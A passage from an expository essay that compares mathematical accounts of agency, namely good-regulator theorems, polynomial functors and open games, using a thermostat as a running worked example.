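The observer then uses R to attribute beliefs to the agent. In state x, the agent counts as believing that the environment is in one of the states y for which (x, y) belongs to R, with no probabilities assigned to those states. For these beliefs to be consistent, the agent's next belief must include every environment state that is still possible after its action and its new reading. It may also include others, which amounts to forgetting. The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator, with sets G and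 R, exactly when these beliefs are consistent, are non-empty for at least one agent state, and always imply that the goal is being met.

A small example shows how much the observer contributes. Suppose a room warms by one degree when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The sensor reads "cold" at 20° or below and "warm" at 21° or above, and the goal is to stay between 19° and 22°. If the thermostat starts in "heating" at 20°, the room warms to 21°, the thermostat switches to "idle", the room cools to 20°, and the cycle repeats. An observer can take R to be the two pairs (heating, 20°) and (idle, 21°), which interprets a heating thermostat as certain that the room is at 20° and an idle one as certain that it is at 21°.

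There is also a larger R, which pairs "heating" with 19°, 20° and 21°, and "idle" with 20°, 21° and 22°. The room stays within the limits from any of these pairs. An observer who chooses this R will describe the same thermostat as unsure which of three temperatures the room is at, and also as forgetting what it could have inferred. If it is heating and then reads "cold", someone with its beliefs could work out that the room is now at exactly 20°, but the thermostat goes back to allowing for anything from 19° to 21°.

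The proof is short because a set that the joint system never leaves and a set of beliefs that stay consistent are the same thing in two notations. So we learn little from the theorem about how regulators work inside. It applies to all good regulators under a minimal definition of regulation, including organisms that regulate their own body temperature, though the beliefs attributed to them are still about their surroundings. Conant and Ashby concluded that engineers should start by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues think their own theorem gives no reason to do so.

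### If a doorstop can be an agent

One objection is that almost anything now counts as an agent. A rock always does the same thing, so its behaviour is deterministic, and by McGregor and colleagues' theorem there is a goal for which behaving exactly like a rock is the only optimal policy. If a policy only has to be optimal, rather than uniquely optimal, even a coin-tossing machine qualifies, because every policy is optimal in a world where success is impossible.

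The researchers largely accept this. McGregor and colleagues state that systems whose behaviour is optimal for some task may have no special detectable feature except determinism, and they question whether agents can in principle be separated from non-agents in this way. Virgo and colleagues describe a doorstop with one state, no sensors and a goal that it achieves by staying still. Their theorem attributes to it a model of its environment and a belief that its goal is being met.

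Virgo and colleagues answer that interpretations can be trivial, and that nobody has to take the trivial ones seriously. The doorstop's belief may describe a complicated set of circumstances, but it never changes. A detective's beliefs change with every clue and interview, and a description of the detective that left them out would miss most of what is going on. Virgo and colleagues say that the detective, unlike the doorstop, is "intertwined" with the environment, and that many systems fall in between. They also hold that interpretations are not arbitrary, because although an observer chooses whether to use one, the patterns in the system that make it possible are real.

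This is a fair defence of the theorems, because they can't cover every regulator without covering doorstops. But it replaces the question of what an agent is with the question of which interpretations are trivial, and it doesn't yet include a way to measure triviality. Checking whether the attributed beliefs change with the machine's state is probably not enough. For example, a device could ignore its sensor and switch a heater on and off according to the digits of pi. McGregor and colleagues' construction gives this device an environment in which success requires exactly those digits, and the belief we attribute to it changes at every step because each step requires the next digit. The interpretation is still trivial, because stating the device's goal takes as long as stating what the device does.

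The theory seems to lack Dennett's original requirement that talk of beliefs and goals should improve our predictions. Biehl and Virgo mention a method for comparing the stances numerically, from Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018), but don't build it into their definition. Virgo and colleagues suggest scoring interpretations, studying all possible boundaries and goals at once, or giving priority to the goal of staying in existence, which has a biological basis. Any of these would give the theory something that behaviour alone doesn't supply.

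### What the observer fixes in advance

In a coalgebra, state matters only through its effect on behaviour. The thermostat with a hidden count is equivalent to the one without, so both correspond to the same element of the final coalgebra. Interpretation maps are an exception because they can depend on state that doesn't affect behaviour. An observer could interpret the count as a belief about how much fuel the furnace has burned, and that belief would update correctly even though the thermostat never acts on it. So an observer may be able to attribute different beliefs to two machines that behave identically. McGregor and colleagues' approach differs from Biehl and Virgo's on this point.

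In all three accounts, the interpreter supplies the goals, as a reward function, a success signal or a good set. Biehl and Virgo note that their machine never observes its rewards, and McGregor and colleagues' policies have no access to the success signal. A causal modeller also has to choose variables before looking for goals, but can then run experiments whose results might show that the system has none. In the three accounts here, the machine's dynamics limit which combinations of beliefs and goals fit, but don't determine a single one.

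A coalgebra also has no general rule for joining it to another. McGregor and colleagues define one way of coupling a policy to an environment, and Virgo and colleagues define another, though rewriting coalgebras as lenses gives a more systematic method. Joining does at least preserve behavioural equivalence, so if we replace a thermostat with a behaviourally equivalent one, the room can't respond any differently.

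The interface is the most rigid part, because F fixes the sets I and O before any states are specified. A thermostat modelled with its heater outputs heat, while one modelled without it outputs "on" or "off". These are coalgebras of different functors, so no homomorphism can compare them until someone translates between the two kinds of output. The interface also can't change while the machine runs. We can represent a melted thermostat as a state that shows "off" forever and ignores every reading, but we can't represent it as having lost its switch.

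## Polynomial functors: an agent is a system whose interface can change with what it does

A thermostat written as a Moore or Mealy machine has a fixed set of inputs, so it still accepts temperature readings after its battery has died. Polynomial functors remove this restriction by giving each output its own set of inputs, so a system can gain or lose inputs depending on what it is doing. The mathematician David Spivak and several collaborators have developed this idea into a general language for interaction, and Toby St Clere Smithe has used it to define agents.

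### Positions and directions

*Polynomial Functors* (Niu and Spivak, 2023) uses the polynomial y⁴ + 1 to describe a coin jar. The term y⁴ represents the jar with its slot open, when it can accept a penny, a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The term 1, or y⁰, represents the jar with its slot closed, when it can accept nothing. Each term is a "position", which is something the system can show to the outside, and its exponent counts the "directions", the inputs the system can receive in that position. The thermostat shows "on" or "off" and can receive "cold" or "warm" in either case, so its polynomial is y² + y², or 2y².

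The coefficients and exponents stand for sets, and a polynomial is a functor because we can put any set in place of y. *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (2026) gives the example y² + y, which turns a set X into the set of all pairs from X together with all single members of X. The polynomial 2y² turns a set of states into all combinations of one of two outputs with a next state for each of two readings, so its coalgebras are Moore machines.

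Two polynomials count as the same if their positions and directions match one to one, whatever the labels. Niu and Spivak point out that a wedding menu of chicken, beef or vegetarian and a text editor's menu of cut, copy and paste are both y³.

### Lenses, and a count of two-state thermostats

A lens from one polynomial to another sends each position of the first to a position of the second, then sends the directions available there back to directions of the first. Niu and Spivak use a lens to connect the coin jar to its owner, who can be needy, greedy or content. The owner keeps the slot open when needy or greedy and closed when content, so the owner's position determines the jar's. The coin that drops in then determines what the owner does. A needy owner spends a penny but saves anything larger, while a greedy one accepts a dime or a quarter and asks for more after a penny or a nickel.

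To count the lenses from p to q, we count the ways to choose a position of q and send its directions back for each position of p, then multiply the counts. For example, in a lens from y³ + 1 to y⁴ + 1, the first position can go to y⁴, with 3⁴ = 81 ways to send four directions back to three, or to 1, with one way because there are no directions to send back. That makes 82 ways. The second position has no directions to receive the four from y⁴, so it can only go to 1, in one way. The total is 82 × 1 = 82.

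A machine with a set of states S is a lens from Sy^S to its interface. The positions of Sy^S are the states, and the directions at each state are all the states the machine might move to. The forward part of the lens gives the output for each state, and the backward part gives the next state for each current state and input.

A two-state thermostat is therefore a lens from 2y² to 2y². For each state, we choose one of two outputs and a next state for each of two readings, so there are 2 × 2² = 8 options per state and 8² = 64 machines in total. Half of them have the same output in both states, so their output never changes. Only two behave like an ordinary thermostat, showing "on" after a cold reading and "off" after a warm one, and they are identical except for the names of their states.

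### Four ways to combine interfaces

We can combine two copies of the thermostat's interface in several ways:

| Operation | Result | What the combined system does |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, + | 4y² | shows one output, from either copy, and receives an input for it |
| Product, × | 4y^(2+2) = 4y⁴ | shows both outputs and receives an input for only one copy |
| Parallel product, ⊗ | 4y^(2×2) = 4y⁴ | shows both outputs and receives an input for each copy |
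| Substitution product, ◁ | 2(2y²)² = 8y⁴ | shows an output, receives an input, then does the same again |

The ordinary and parallel products agree here only because 2 + 2 = 2 × 2. With three possible readings, the ordinary product would be 4y⁶ and the parallel product would be 4y⁹.

Niu and Spivak describe how a system runs over several steps with the substitution product, which puts one polynomial in place of the y in another. For a system with two outputs and two possible readings, two steps give 2y² ◁ 2y² = 2(2y²)² = 8y⁴. Each position of 8y⁴ consists of an output now and a plan for the next output after each possible reading, so there are 2 × 2² = 8 positions. A direction is a sequence of two readings, so there are four at each position. The order of the factors matters. The product y² ◁ 2y is (2y)² = 4y², because a system that receives a reading before showing one of two outputs has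 four possible plans. But 2y ◁ y² is 2y², because the system has to show its output before the reading arrives.

### Wiring the thermostat to the room

We can make the room deterministic by rounding the chances of warmth to 0 or 1. A cold room then becomes warm if the heater is on and stays cold if it is off, while a warm room stays warm. The room shows "cold" or "warm" and receives "on" or "off", so its interface is also 2y². With the labels changed, the room is one of the 64 machines.

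The thermostat and the room together have the interface 2y² ⊗ 2y², or 4y⁴. A lens from 4y⁴ to y makes them a closed system, because y has one position and one direction, which leaves an outsider nothing to observe or decide. Such a lens assigns a pair of inputs to each of the four pairs of outputs, so there are 4⁴ = 256 of them. The ordinary one passes the temperature to the thermostat and the setting to the room. If the thermostat starts out heating a cold room, then after one step the room is warm but the thermostat still shows "on", because it responds to the previous reading. It switches off one step later, and nothing changes after that.

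The electrician who crosses the wires replaces this lens with another of the 256, which passes the opposite setting to the room. The thermostat then stays on and the room stays cold forever. In the causal graph, the electrician changed the mechanism of the room's next temperature, but here both machines are unchanged and the fault is in the connection between them.

Both machines are Moore machines, so the circular equations of the heater that never fails can't arise. But this makes the thermostat react with a delay, which matters more when we restore the original chances. Lenses can't represent chance, because their backward part gives a single next state. *Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) replaces that single state with a probability distribution over next states. The output remains a fixed function of the state, because it determines which inputs are available, so a noisy sensor's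 latest reading has to be part of the state. With the original chances, the delayed thermostat averages about 0.66 per step, compared with 0.76 for one that reacts at once and 0.65 for a heater that is always on.

We can recover the lost 0.10 by making the thermostat part of the wiring. A lens from the room's interface, 2y², to y chooses a setting for each temperature. There are 2 × 2 = 4 such lenses, one for each possible thermostat rule. Written this way, the usual rule reacts at once, but the thermostat is no longer a system with its own states and interface. It is now a connection from the room to itself. A modeller can therefore treat the same thermostat as a machine or as wiring, depending on how much delay they want to represent.

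### What happens when the battery dies

Suppose the thermostat's display goes blank when its battery dies, so "blank" is a third position. If a blank thermostat can still receive one input, which only marks the passing of a step, the interface is 2y² + y. If it can receive none, the interface is 2y² + 1, and a machine that reaches the blank position has no next state. Niu and Spivak use a polynomial like 2y² + 1 for automata that halt as soon as they accept a word.

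The difference matters when we connect the thermostat to the room. The first version gives (2y² + y) ⊗ 2y² = 4y⁴ + 2y². When the display is blank, the wiring still has to give the room a setting, presumably "off", and the room keeps updating. The second version gives (2y² + 1) ⊗ 2y² = 4y⁴ + 2. The two positions with a blank display, one for a cold room and one for a warm room, have no directions, so there is no lens to y. Every part of a parallel product must receive an input at every step, and the dead thermostat can't receive one, so the room can't update either.

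We could still wire the second version to y + 1, where the extra position means everything has halted. Niu and Spivak do this for two bodies that stop when they collide. But for the world to continue after an agent dies, the modeller has to leave the dead agent at least one direction.

The available directions can depend on what a system shows, but not on a hidden state. Niu and Spivak defend this by saying that an interface should capture everything about how a system interacts with the outside. If the options changed without any visible sign, an outsider wouldn't know to treat the system differently. So a dead thermostat whose display is stuck on "off" must still accept both readings and ignore them. Smithe's example of a changing interface is a person closing their eyes, which fits well because other people can see it. Someone with hidden earplugs fits less well, because we would have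 to describe them as hearing every word and ignoring it, or add a position that nobody nearby can distinguish from the ordinary one.

### Connections that depend on what the parts are doing

A lens chooses directions separately for each combination of positions, so the connections between systems can change as the systems change. Niu and Spivak give the example of a single lens that covers a hand catching, carrying and dropping a piece of chalk. The hand shows its height and whether its fingers are pressed together, and it receives the chalk's height. Loose chalk receives only whether something is pressing it, and the lens passes on the fingers' pressure only when the hand and the chalk are at the same height. Once caught, the chalk also receives the hand's height and moves with the hand.

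In another of their examples, two connected boxes exert forces on each other until a force exceeds a threshold. The connection then snaps, and each box receives only forces from outside. They also describe a network of cells whose states together determine which cells observe which others.

This is useful for describing agents that pick up tools or lose contact with one another, but it doesn't make the tool part of the agent. The hand's interface is the same whether or not it holds the chalk, and only the chalk's interface changes. A modeller who thinks a carpenter and a hammer form one agent would have to put a new boundary around both.

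A lens also has no memory, so what it connects at each moment depends only on the current positions. The polynomial [p, q], whose positions are the lenses from p to q, allows for wiring that changes with experience. A machine with this interface outputs a lens at each step and chooses the next one based on what passes through. Spivak and Brandon Shapiro have used such machines to describe neural networks that adjust their weights and prediction markets in which successful traders gain influence.

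### Interfaces that nobody has to list in one polynomial

The polynomial 2y² + y stays the same even when the battery dies and the interface seems to change, so it has to list every mode the thermostat will ever have. *Interactions that reshape the interfaces of the interacting parties* (Spivak, 2026) replaces the single polynomial with a polynomial tree. Each node carries a polynomial as its interface, and each combination of an output and an input leads to another node with the next interface.

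For example, a server's first interface might be y² + 1. The user can try to log in, which succeeds or fails, or can quit. The interface includes queries and changes to the data only after a successful login. In chess, the positions are White's legal moves and the directions are Black's replies, so both change after every move. A strategy for White that never loses is a map into the chess tree from the tree that has y at every node, because such a map specifies a move for White and how to continue after every reply.

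Spivak proves that polynomial trees have their own parallel product and trees of possible connections. The older theory, including its wiring with memory, is the special case of the new one in which every node carries the same polynomial. The most ambitious application is an image generator that increases its resolution once it has learned all it can at the current one, but Spivak calls the example speculative and has not implemented it.

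Death is still hard to model, as the example of a stem cell with three receptors shows. Depending on the signals its receptors receive, the cell can remain a stem cell, become a neuron with one receptor, or die. If it dies, its next interface is 0, the polynomial with no positions. Spivak shows that a complete plan of behaviour, with an output at every step and a continuation for every input, exists only if every node it can reach has at least one position. If a strong signal on the third receptor always kills the cell, no complete plan can exist, because it would need an output after death. Giving the dead cell the interface y, like the thermostat with a flat battery, would avoid the problem.

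Trees are far more flexible than single polynomials, but the modeller still has to specify the whole tree at the start, with a branch for every possible history. Spivak also fixes the allowed set sizes in advance, such as all the finite ones, though this rules out very little in practice. The more serious restriction is that every influence on a system has to arrive as one of its directions. A thermostat can now melt and lose its switch, which a machine with a fixed interface could not do, but only if "melting heat" is already listed among its inputs. Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, who is made of the same stuff as everything else in her world, can be changed in ways that no one has listed.

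### Bodies as polynomials

*Polynomial Life* (Smithe, 2021) uses polynomials to describe living things. On this account, all of an organism's interactions pass through the boundary of its body, and it acts by changing the shape of that boundary. The positions of its polynomial are the shapes the body can take, and the directions at each position are the signals that can reach the body in that shape. When a hedgehog rolls into a ball, harm to its soft belly is no longer among its directions. Shapes can also be abstract, so someone who joins a video call changes shape too.

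The polynomial describes only the body. Smithe separately adds the behaviours possible for such a body, including random ones. Smithe also adds "statistical games", which score a system on how well it infers the causes of its sensations. One possible score is free energy, the quantity that active inference agents minimise.

Smithe believes polynomials are enough to make the idea of a Markov blanket precise and to clear up much of the confusion about it. This seems half right. A polynomial interface requires only that influences pass through the boundary, not that the inside and outside be statistically independent given the boundary, so it can describe a thermostat with a memory. But critics of Markov blankets doubted that the mathematics could find an agent's boundary in nature. Polynomials don't help find it, because the modeller has to supply the interface before describing any dynamics.

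### An agent as a model and a controller

Smithe (2024) asks how to model an agent as it gets on a bicycle or begins to drive a car. Standard active inference has no agreed answer, because its agents have fixed sets of actions and observations. Smithe instead gives the agent a polynomial interface p and defines an agent as two connected parts. One is a generative model, a machine with interface p and random transitions, which predicts how the surroundings will respond to actions. The other is a controller with interface [p, y], which supplies the actions.

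For a thermostat, the generative model is a model of the room, so p is 2y². The controller's interface [2y², y] is 4y². Its four positions are the lenses from 2y² to y, which are the thermostat rules, and its two directions are the temperatures. At each step, the controller outputs a rule, and the temperature determines which setting the rule gives. The controller's states are probability distributions over the model's states, and Smithe interprets these distributions as beliefs.

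If the model uses the original chances of warmth, a sensible controller would always put forward "on if cold, off if warm". After a cold reading, it would move to the state that gives a warm room probability 0.9, and after a warm reading, to the state that gives it 0.8. But Smithe's definition specifies only the kinds of input and output that the controller's functions must have, and doesn't require them to follow Bayes' theorem or choose good actions. A controller that puts forward "always on" at every step and stays in the state that gives warmth probability 0.5 also satisfies the definition. Smithe intends controllers to infer the state of the world and minimise expected free energy, but that requirement comes from active inference, and one could add it equally well to a model written in another language.

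The polynomial interface is more useful when the available actions vary. In standard active inference, any sequence of actions is a valid plan, but a polynomial makes only some actions available in each position. A program could therefore check a plan before the agent carries it out and reject, for example, one that queries a server before logging in. Smithe sees this as a step towards formally verifying the behaviour of AI systems.

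Smithe also sketches "manager" agents, which connect lower-level agents into a group with a single interface. The manager's model predicts what the group will show to the outside and produces the actions it passes down to the lower-level models. Another type of agent would act by changing an agent's structure, including its interface. Goals would be logical statements about a system that someone could check in each setting where the system operates. Smithe presents the paper as an announcement of work in progress, and most of these proposals have no worked examples or simulations.

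### Does a language for all interaction explain agents?

Polynomial functors describe coin jars, chalk and chess as easily as people, so they arguably reveal little about agents in particular. Niu and Spivak call their polynomials models of decision-making agents, but nothing in the mathematics marks a system as having beliefs or goals. The greedy owner of the coin jar, who can accept, reject or ask for more, has the same polynomial as the wedding menu, y³. The thermostat and the room have the same interface, and the parallel product treats them alike. We know which is supposed to control the other only because we know what the labels mean.

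Two systems having matching polynomials is therefore weak evidence that they are alike. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses polynomials to compare software built from AI agents with networks of genes that regulate one another. It claims only that descriptions of their interfaces correspond, and explicitly does not claim that the systems share mechanisms or dynamics. This caution is justified because a thermostat and a room share an interface but do quite different things.

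Niu and Spivak offer the language of polynomial functors as a common framework to which people in other fields bring their own knowledge, so they reasonably don't expect it to supply a theory of any one subject. Smithe adds that realistic systems of many agents would be too complex to handle without a systematic way to combine their parts. On this view, a system is an agent because of extra structure, such as a model, a controller and a goal, and the polynomials describe how the pieces fit together.

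This answers the complaint about generality, because probability theory also covers far more than agents and is still useful for studying them. But it doesn't yet show that polynomials give agent foundations anything it would otherwise lack. Richens and Everitt combined causal graphs with an assumption about good decisions and proved something about what an agent must encode. The theorems about polynomials mostly concern interfaces and how they combine. A more persuasive result would be a proof that a manager agent meets its safety constraints whenever the agents below it meet theirs, even as their interfaces change. Smithe hopes that the logic of systems will eventually make such proofs possible.

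## Open games: an agent is a choice that is best given everything around it

A polynomial functor lists what a system can show and receive, but it doesn't rank the system's choices. Open games treat an agent as a point in a larger process where someone chooses, and their definition includes a test of whether that choice is the best one given its surroundings.

Game theorists usually analyse a game as a single object, with all its players and payoffs listed from the start. *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) gives games open ends so that large economic models can be built out of small ones.

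### Four parts and a context

The interface of an open game consists of four sets. An observation from a set X comes in, and a move from a set Y goes out. A payoff from a set R then comes back, and the game can pass something from a set S further back, to whoever acted earlier. The game itself has four parts:

1. A set Σ of strategies.
2. A play function P: Σ × X → Y, which gives the move for each strategy and observation.
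3. A feedback function C: Σ × X × R → S, which turns the incoming payoff into whatever the game passes back. Ghani and colleagues call it "coplay".
4. A best-response relation B, which depends on the context and matches each strategy with the best responses to it.

A context is a pair (x, k). The history x is the observation produced by what happened before. The continuation k is a function from Y to R that gives the payoff each move would bring. A strategy is an equilibrium in a context if it is a best response to itself. For each strategy, play and feedback together form a lens, because moves travel forward and payoffs back.

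Feedback is the least familiar part. Ghani and colleagues illustrate it with someone who gives a friend money to buy a bottle of champagne. The friend sees the money, buys the bottle from a shop that isn't yet in the model, and brings it back. The friend's feedback function describes this last step, and the bottle determines the first person's payoff.

The simplest open game with a real choice is a decision. Its strategies are all the functions from X to Y, it passes nothing back, and a strategy is best in the context (x, k) if its move at x gives the highest value of k. An ordinary function from X to Y also counts as an open game, with one strategy and no players. That strategy is an equilibrium in every context because, as Hedges (2019) explains in *The game semantics of game theory*, a strategy fails to be a Nash equilibrium only if some player would gain by switching.

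### The thermostat's four strategies

Treated as a decision, the thermostat has X = {cold, warm}, Y = {on, off} and numerical payoffs. Its strategies are the four possible rules from X to Y. In a cold room, the continuation gives 0.6 for "on" and 0.1 for "off". In a warm room, it gives 0.65 for "on" and 0.8 for "off".

| Strategy | Equilibrium in the cold context? | Equilibrium in the warm context? |
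|---|---|---|
| always on | yes | no |
| always off | no | yes |
| on if cold, off if warm | yes | yes |
| off if cold, on if warm | no | no |

Each context has two equilibria because it tests a strategy only at the history that occurred. In a cold room, a thermostat stuck on passes, as does one that works. Only the usual rule passes in both contexts.

If an electrician crosses the wires, the payoffs in a cold room become −0.2 for "on" and 0.9 for "off", and the other two strategies replace the two that were equilibria there. Kenton and colleagues had to test experimentally whether a system would respond to such a change, but a decision in an open game responds by definition. The decision therefore represents whoever would choose the rule, such as the designer, and not the device on the wall. We could write the installed device as a function with no players, but then it would still be in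 equilibrium with its wires crossed and the room freezing.

Hedges points out that optimality is a counterfactual property of strategies. Turning on in a cold room is best only because "off" would have earned 0.1. In a causal game, that 0.1 would come from an intervention, but in an open game the modeller has already supplied it in the continuation.

### Joining games in sequence and side by side

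Suppose a game G is followed by a game H, and G's moves are H's observations. Fix a strategy σ for G, a strategy τ for H and a context (x, k) for the whole. The context for H has G's move as its history, and k as its continuation. The context for G has x as its history, and its continuation is

k′(y) = C_H(τ, y, k(P_H(τ, y))).

Read from the inside out, the expression means that G plays y, H replies according to τ, the outside world returns the payoff k for that reply, and H passes something back to G. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium of the whole game if each strategy is an equilibrium in its own local context.

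When two games run side by side, the players in each game don't see the moves made in the other. Each game's local continuation holds the other game's strategy fixed and returns only the payoffs for its own game.

For example, suppose two players each choose a or b. Each receives 1 if both choose a, 2 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. If the second player chooses a, the first faces a continuation with k(a) = 1 and k(b) = 0, so a is best. If the second chooses b, then k(a) = 0 and k(b) = 2, so b is best. The same is true with the players swapped, so the equilibria are (a, a) and (b, b).

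In a sequential version of the game, the second player sees the first player's choice before choosing. Composition normally hides that choice from everyone except the second player, so the modeller has to add a copy of it for the payoff to depend on it. The second player has four strategies, so there are eight strategy pairs, and three of them are equilibria. In two, the first player chooses b and the second either copies the first or always chooses b. In the third, the first player chooses a and the second would choose a whatever the first player did.

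The third equilibrium looks wrong because a second player who saw b would do better to choose b as well. It still counts as an equilibrium because the second decision is tested only at the history a, just as the thermostat's rule for warm rooms goes untested in a cold one. Game theorists exclude such cases with a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which only the equilibrium with the copying player meets. Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2019) point out in *Bayesian open games* that ordinary composition yields Nash equilibria and that subgame perfection needs a further operator.

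### Can we find equilibria piece by piece?

The prisoner's dilemma is a good reason to doubt that equilibria can be built from parts. Two players receive 2 each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, so both defect, although a single agent in control of both choices would cooperate. Ghani and colleagues describe such emergent effects as the main obstacle to a compositional theory, and call the existence of such a theory "somewhat surprising".

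Open games overcome this obstacle because a part has equilibria only relative to a context, and joining parts changes their contexts. In the two-choice game, a and b are each sometimes the best choice, but (a, b) is not an equilibrium. To check (a, b), we test the first choice in the context where the other player chooses b, and it fails.

The pair (a, a) passes both tests, although both players would be better off with (b, b). Like Nash equilibrium, composition guarantees that nobody would gain by switching alone, but it doesn't guarantee a good result for the group. Ghani and colleagues show that their construction gives exactly the usual best responses for games with simultaneous moves, and for finite games where players move in a fixed order and see every earlier move.

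Each part's local context depends on the strategies in all the other parts, so we can't solve a part once and reuse the answer anywhere. We have to know what the part would do in every possible context, or recompute it each time. Ghani and colleagues hope that algorithms can exploit how a game is built from its parts, since the known results on how hard equilibria are to find usually treat a game as a single unit.

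### What the diagrams guarantee

Ghani and colleagues prove that open games form a symmetric monoidal category. We can therefore compose games end to end, place them side by side, and swap games that are side by side, and these operations are compatible with each other. For example, if two sequences of games run side by side, we get the same game whether we first build each sequence or first pair up the steps. A drawing of boxes and wires therefore defines one game, whatever order we assemble it in, and sliding the boxes around without breaking a connection doesn't change that game.

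The one restriction is that wires can bend back in only one direction. An outcome can become the payoff that an earlier player was reasoning about, but a player can't observe a payoff before moving. Hedges constructs a variant without this restriction, in which two players can each base their move on the other's. Play can then deadlock because each player is waiting for the other to move first.

Drawing is also easier than calculating by hand, which quickly becomes tedious. Ghani and colleagues developed their definitions alongside a prototype in the programming language Haskell. They also began work on a diagram editor, a compiler that translates diagrams into formulas, and an engine that simulates games and checks their equilibria.

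The theorem holds only if we count certain games as the same. Two open games are equal if their strategies match one to one and the matching preserves play, feedback and best responses. By this standard, the complete prisoner's dilemma equals a game in which one player chooses from the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and wants the largest. Each game has four strategies, one of which is the best response to all four. Ghani and colleagues regard this as a technicality, which disappears if we keep track of the matchings. But it shows that games can count as equal even when they have different numbers of players.

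### Goals as selection functions

Payoffs don't have to be numbers, and agents don't have to maximise them. A selection function takes a continuation and returns the set of moves an agent would accept. The standard one, argmax, returns the moves with the highest payoff. A thermostat might instead accept any setting with a payoff of at least 0.5. It would then accept only "on" in a cold room and either setting in a warm one, so "always on" would be an equilibrium in both contexts, as would the usual rule.

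Ghani and colleagues give an example without ordinary payoffs. Each of two players receives the other's choice as the outcome. One selection function accepts a move that matches the outcome, and another accepts a move that differs from it. Two players with the first function try to coordinate, and two with the second try to make different choices. If each player has a different function, the game is matching pennies, which has no equilibrium unless the players can choose at random.

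A selection function describes what an agent accepts but not where its goal came from. CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* likewise defines having preferences as choosing actions that bring about some states of the world and avoid others. It gives the thermostat as an extreme case, in which the designer imposed the preferences. The post proposes neural networks whose architecture would guarantee certain preferences whatever the network learned. It concedes that such a system would be only as safe as its internal model of the world was accurate. The proposal still needed funding.

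Selection functions combine well when agents act side by side. According to *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025), they are harder to combine when games are played in sequence, because earlier methods required the modeller to supply the first game's payoffs from outside. Those payoffs depend on what happens in the second game, and an open game's feedback function computes them.

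### Who owns a decision?

If one person makes both choices in the two-choice game, they can compare all four pairs, so they choose (b, b), and (a, a) is no longer an equilibrium. But in the original theory of open games, the diagram is the same as for two players, with two decision boxes and the same wires to the payoffs. Each box optimises separately, even if both belong to the same person. In *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2021) observe that the original theory conflates agents with decisions.

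In *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (2021), Capucci, Ghani and colleagues build an open game with agency from an arena, which describes how play unfolds, and a separate selection function, which describes what the players want. The arena is a lens with an extra pair of wires for its controllers. Strategies from a set Ω enter through one wire, and rewards from a set ℧ leave through the other. Once a context closes the remaining ends, the arena becomes a function from Ω to ℧, and the selection function takes this function and returns the acceptable strategies.

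In the two-choice game, Ω contains the four pairs of choices, and ℧ contains pairs of rewards. Two owners and one owner then differ only in what we attach to these wires:

| Pair of choices | Rewards | Accepted by two players | Accepted by one player |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, a) | 1, 1 | yes | no |
| (a, b) | 0, 0 | no | no |
| (b, a) | 0, 0 | no | no |
| (b, b) | 2, 2 | yes | yes |

For two players, we combine two copies of argmax with the Nash product, which selects a pair of choices if each player's choice is best while the other's stays fixed. For one player, we add the two rewards and use a single argmax over all four pairs. Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues make the same comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, where two players both defect but one player who makes both choices cooperates.

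The strategy wires can also represent ignorance. A thermostat with a broken sensor has to use the same setting in a cold room and a warm one. We can model this by copying one choice to both cases, which leaves only "always on" and "always off". Capucci, Ghani and colleagues use this device to translate extensive form games (games drawn as trees) into open games with agency. The translation preserves the Nash equilibria, even when players don't know where they are in the tree. It also relies on operators that let the environment or the players determine which arena comes next. The Haskell software already used limited versions of these operators.

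The modeller has to attach the selection functions last, because two players' separate goals don't determine the goal of a single player who replaces them. That player might maximise the sum of the rewards or care only about the first reward. Capucci, Ghani and colleagues say that preferences are not compositional and leave improving this step to later work. The compositional part of the theory therefore describes the situation the agents are in, and the modeller still has to specify by hand who the agents are and what they want.

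### Chance and hidden information

The original open games are deterministic, and their players know all the payoffs. Adding chance was harder than Bolt and colleagues had expected. When two lenses run in sequence, the backward pass recomputes the first lens's forward move. If that move involved a coin toss, the second toss might come out differently from the first. Optics, which generalise lenses, solve this by storing what happened in the forward pass and making it available to the backward pass.

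The context must also include a third part, a hidden state that the player can't observe but that may affect both the observation and the payoff. A Bayesian agent starts with the correct probabilities, updates them on its observation, and maximises its expected payoff. Its strategy must be best at every observation that has a positive probability, not just at one history. So if the room is cold half the time and the sensor is accurate, the usual thermostat rule is the only equilibrium.

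The result changes if the sensor is right only three times in four. After a "warm" reading, the room is cold with probability 0.25, so the expected payoff of "on" is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.65, or about 0.64. For "off" it is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.8, or about 0.63. "On" is also better after a "cold" reading, so the best rule is to ignore the sensor and leave the heater on.

Bolt and colleagues show that their framework covers standard Bayesian games, in which players have private information and shared beliefs about how likely each possibility is. It also allows random strategies, so matching pennies now has an equilibrium. The agents are still idealised, because they always have the right prior and update it without error.

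### Adding memory and learning

An open game is played once. Its history records what came before, but a decision carries no state from one play to the next. To model a thermostat that waits for two cold readings, we would have to include both readings in the observation. Ghani and colleagues left repeated games for later work, although repetition can change the outcome. For example, cooperation becomes possible for selfish players if they repeat the prisoner's dilemma forever.

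Categorical cybernetics is a wider theory of processes that interact with an environment and have a controller. Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues build it from parametrised optics, which are optics with the same extra wires as an arena. In a neural network, the parameters come in through these wires and suggested changes to them go out. Gradient descent, the standard training method, replaces the selection function, so the theory describes how an agent improves rather than just whether it has reached an optimum.

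Open games also raise the question of ownership. A generative adversarial network has a generator, which makes fake images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator appears twice in the diagram, once for each kind of image, but it is a single player because the same parameters are copied to both places.

*Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2024) applies the language to reinforcement learning. It starts with the value of each state, the total reward expected from it. Suppose the thermostat follows its usual rule and each step's payoff counts half as much as the one before. An optic sends the room's current temperature forward to the next one, then sends back the payoff plus half the new temperature's value. If all the values start at zero, one pass gives 0.6 for cold and 0.8 for warm. A second pass gives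 0.99 and 1.18, and further passes approach 1.37 and 1.56.

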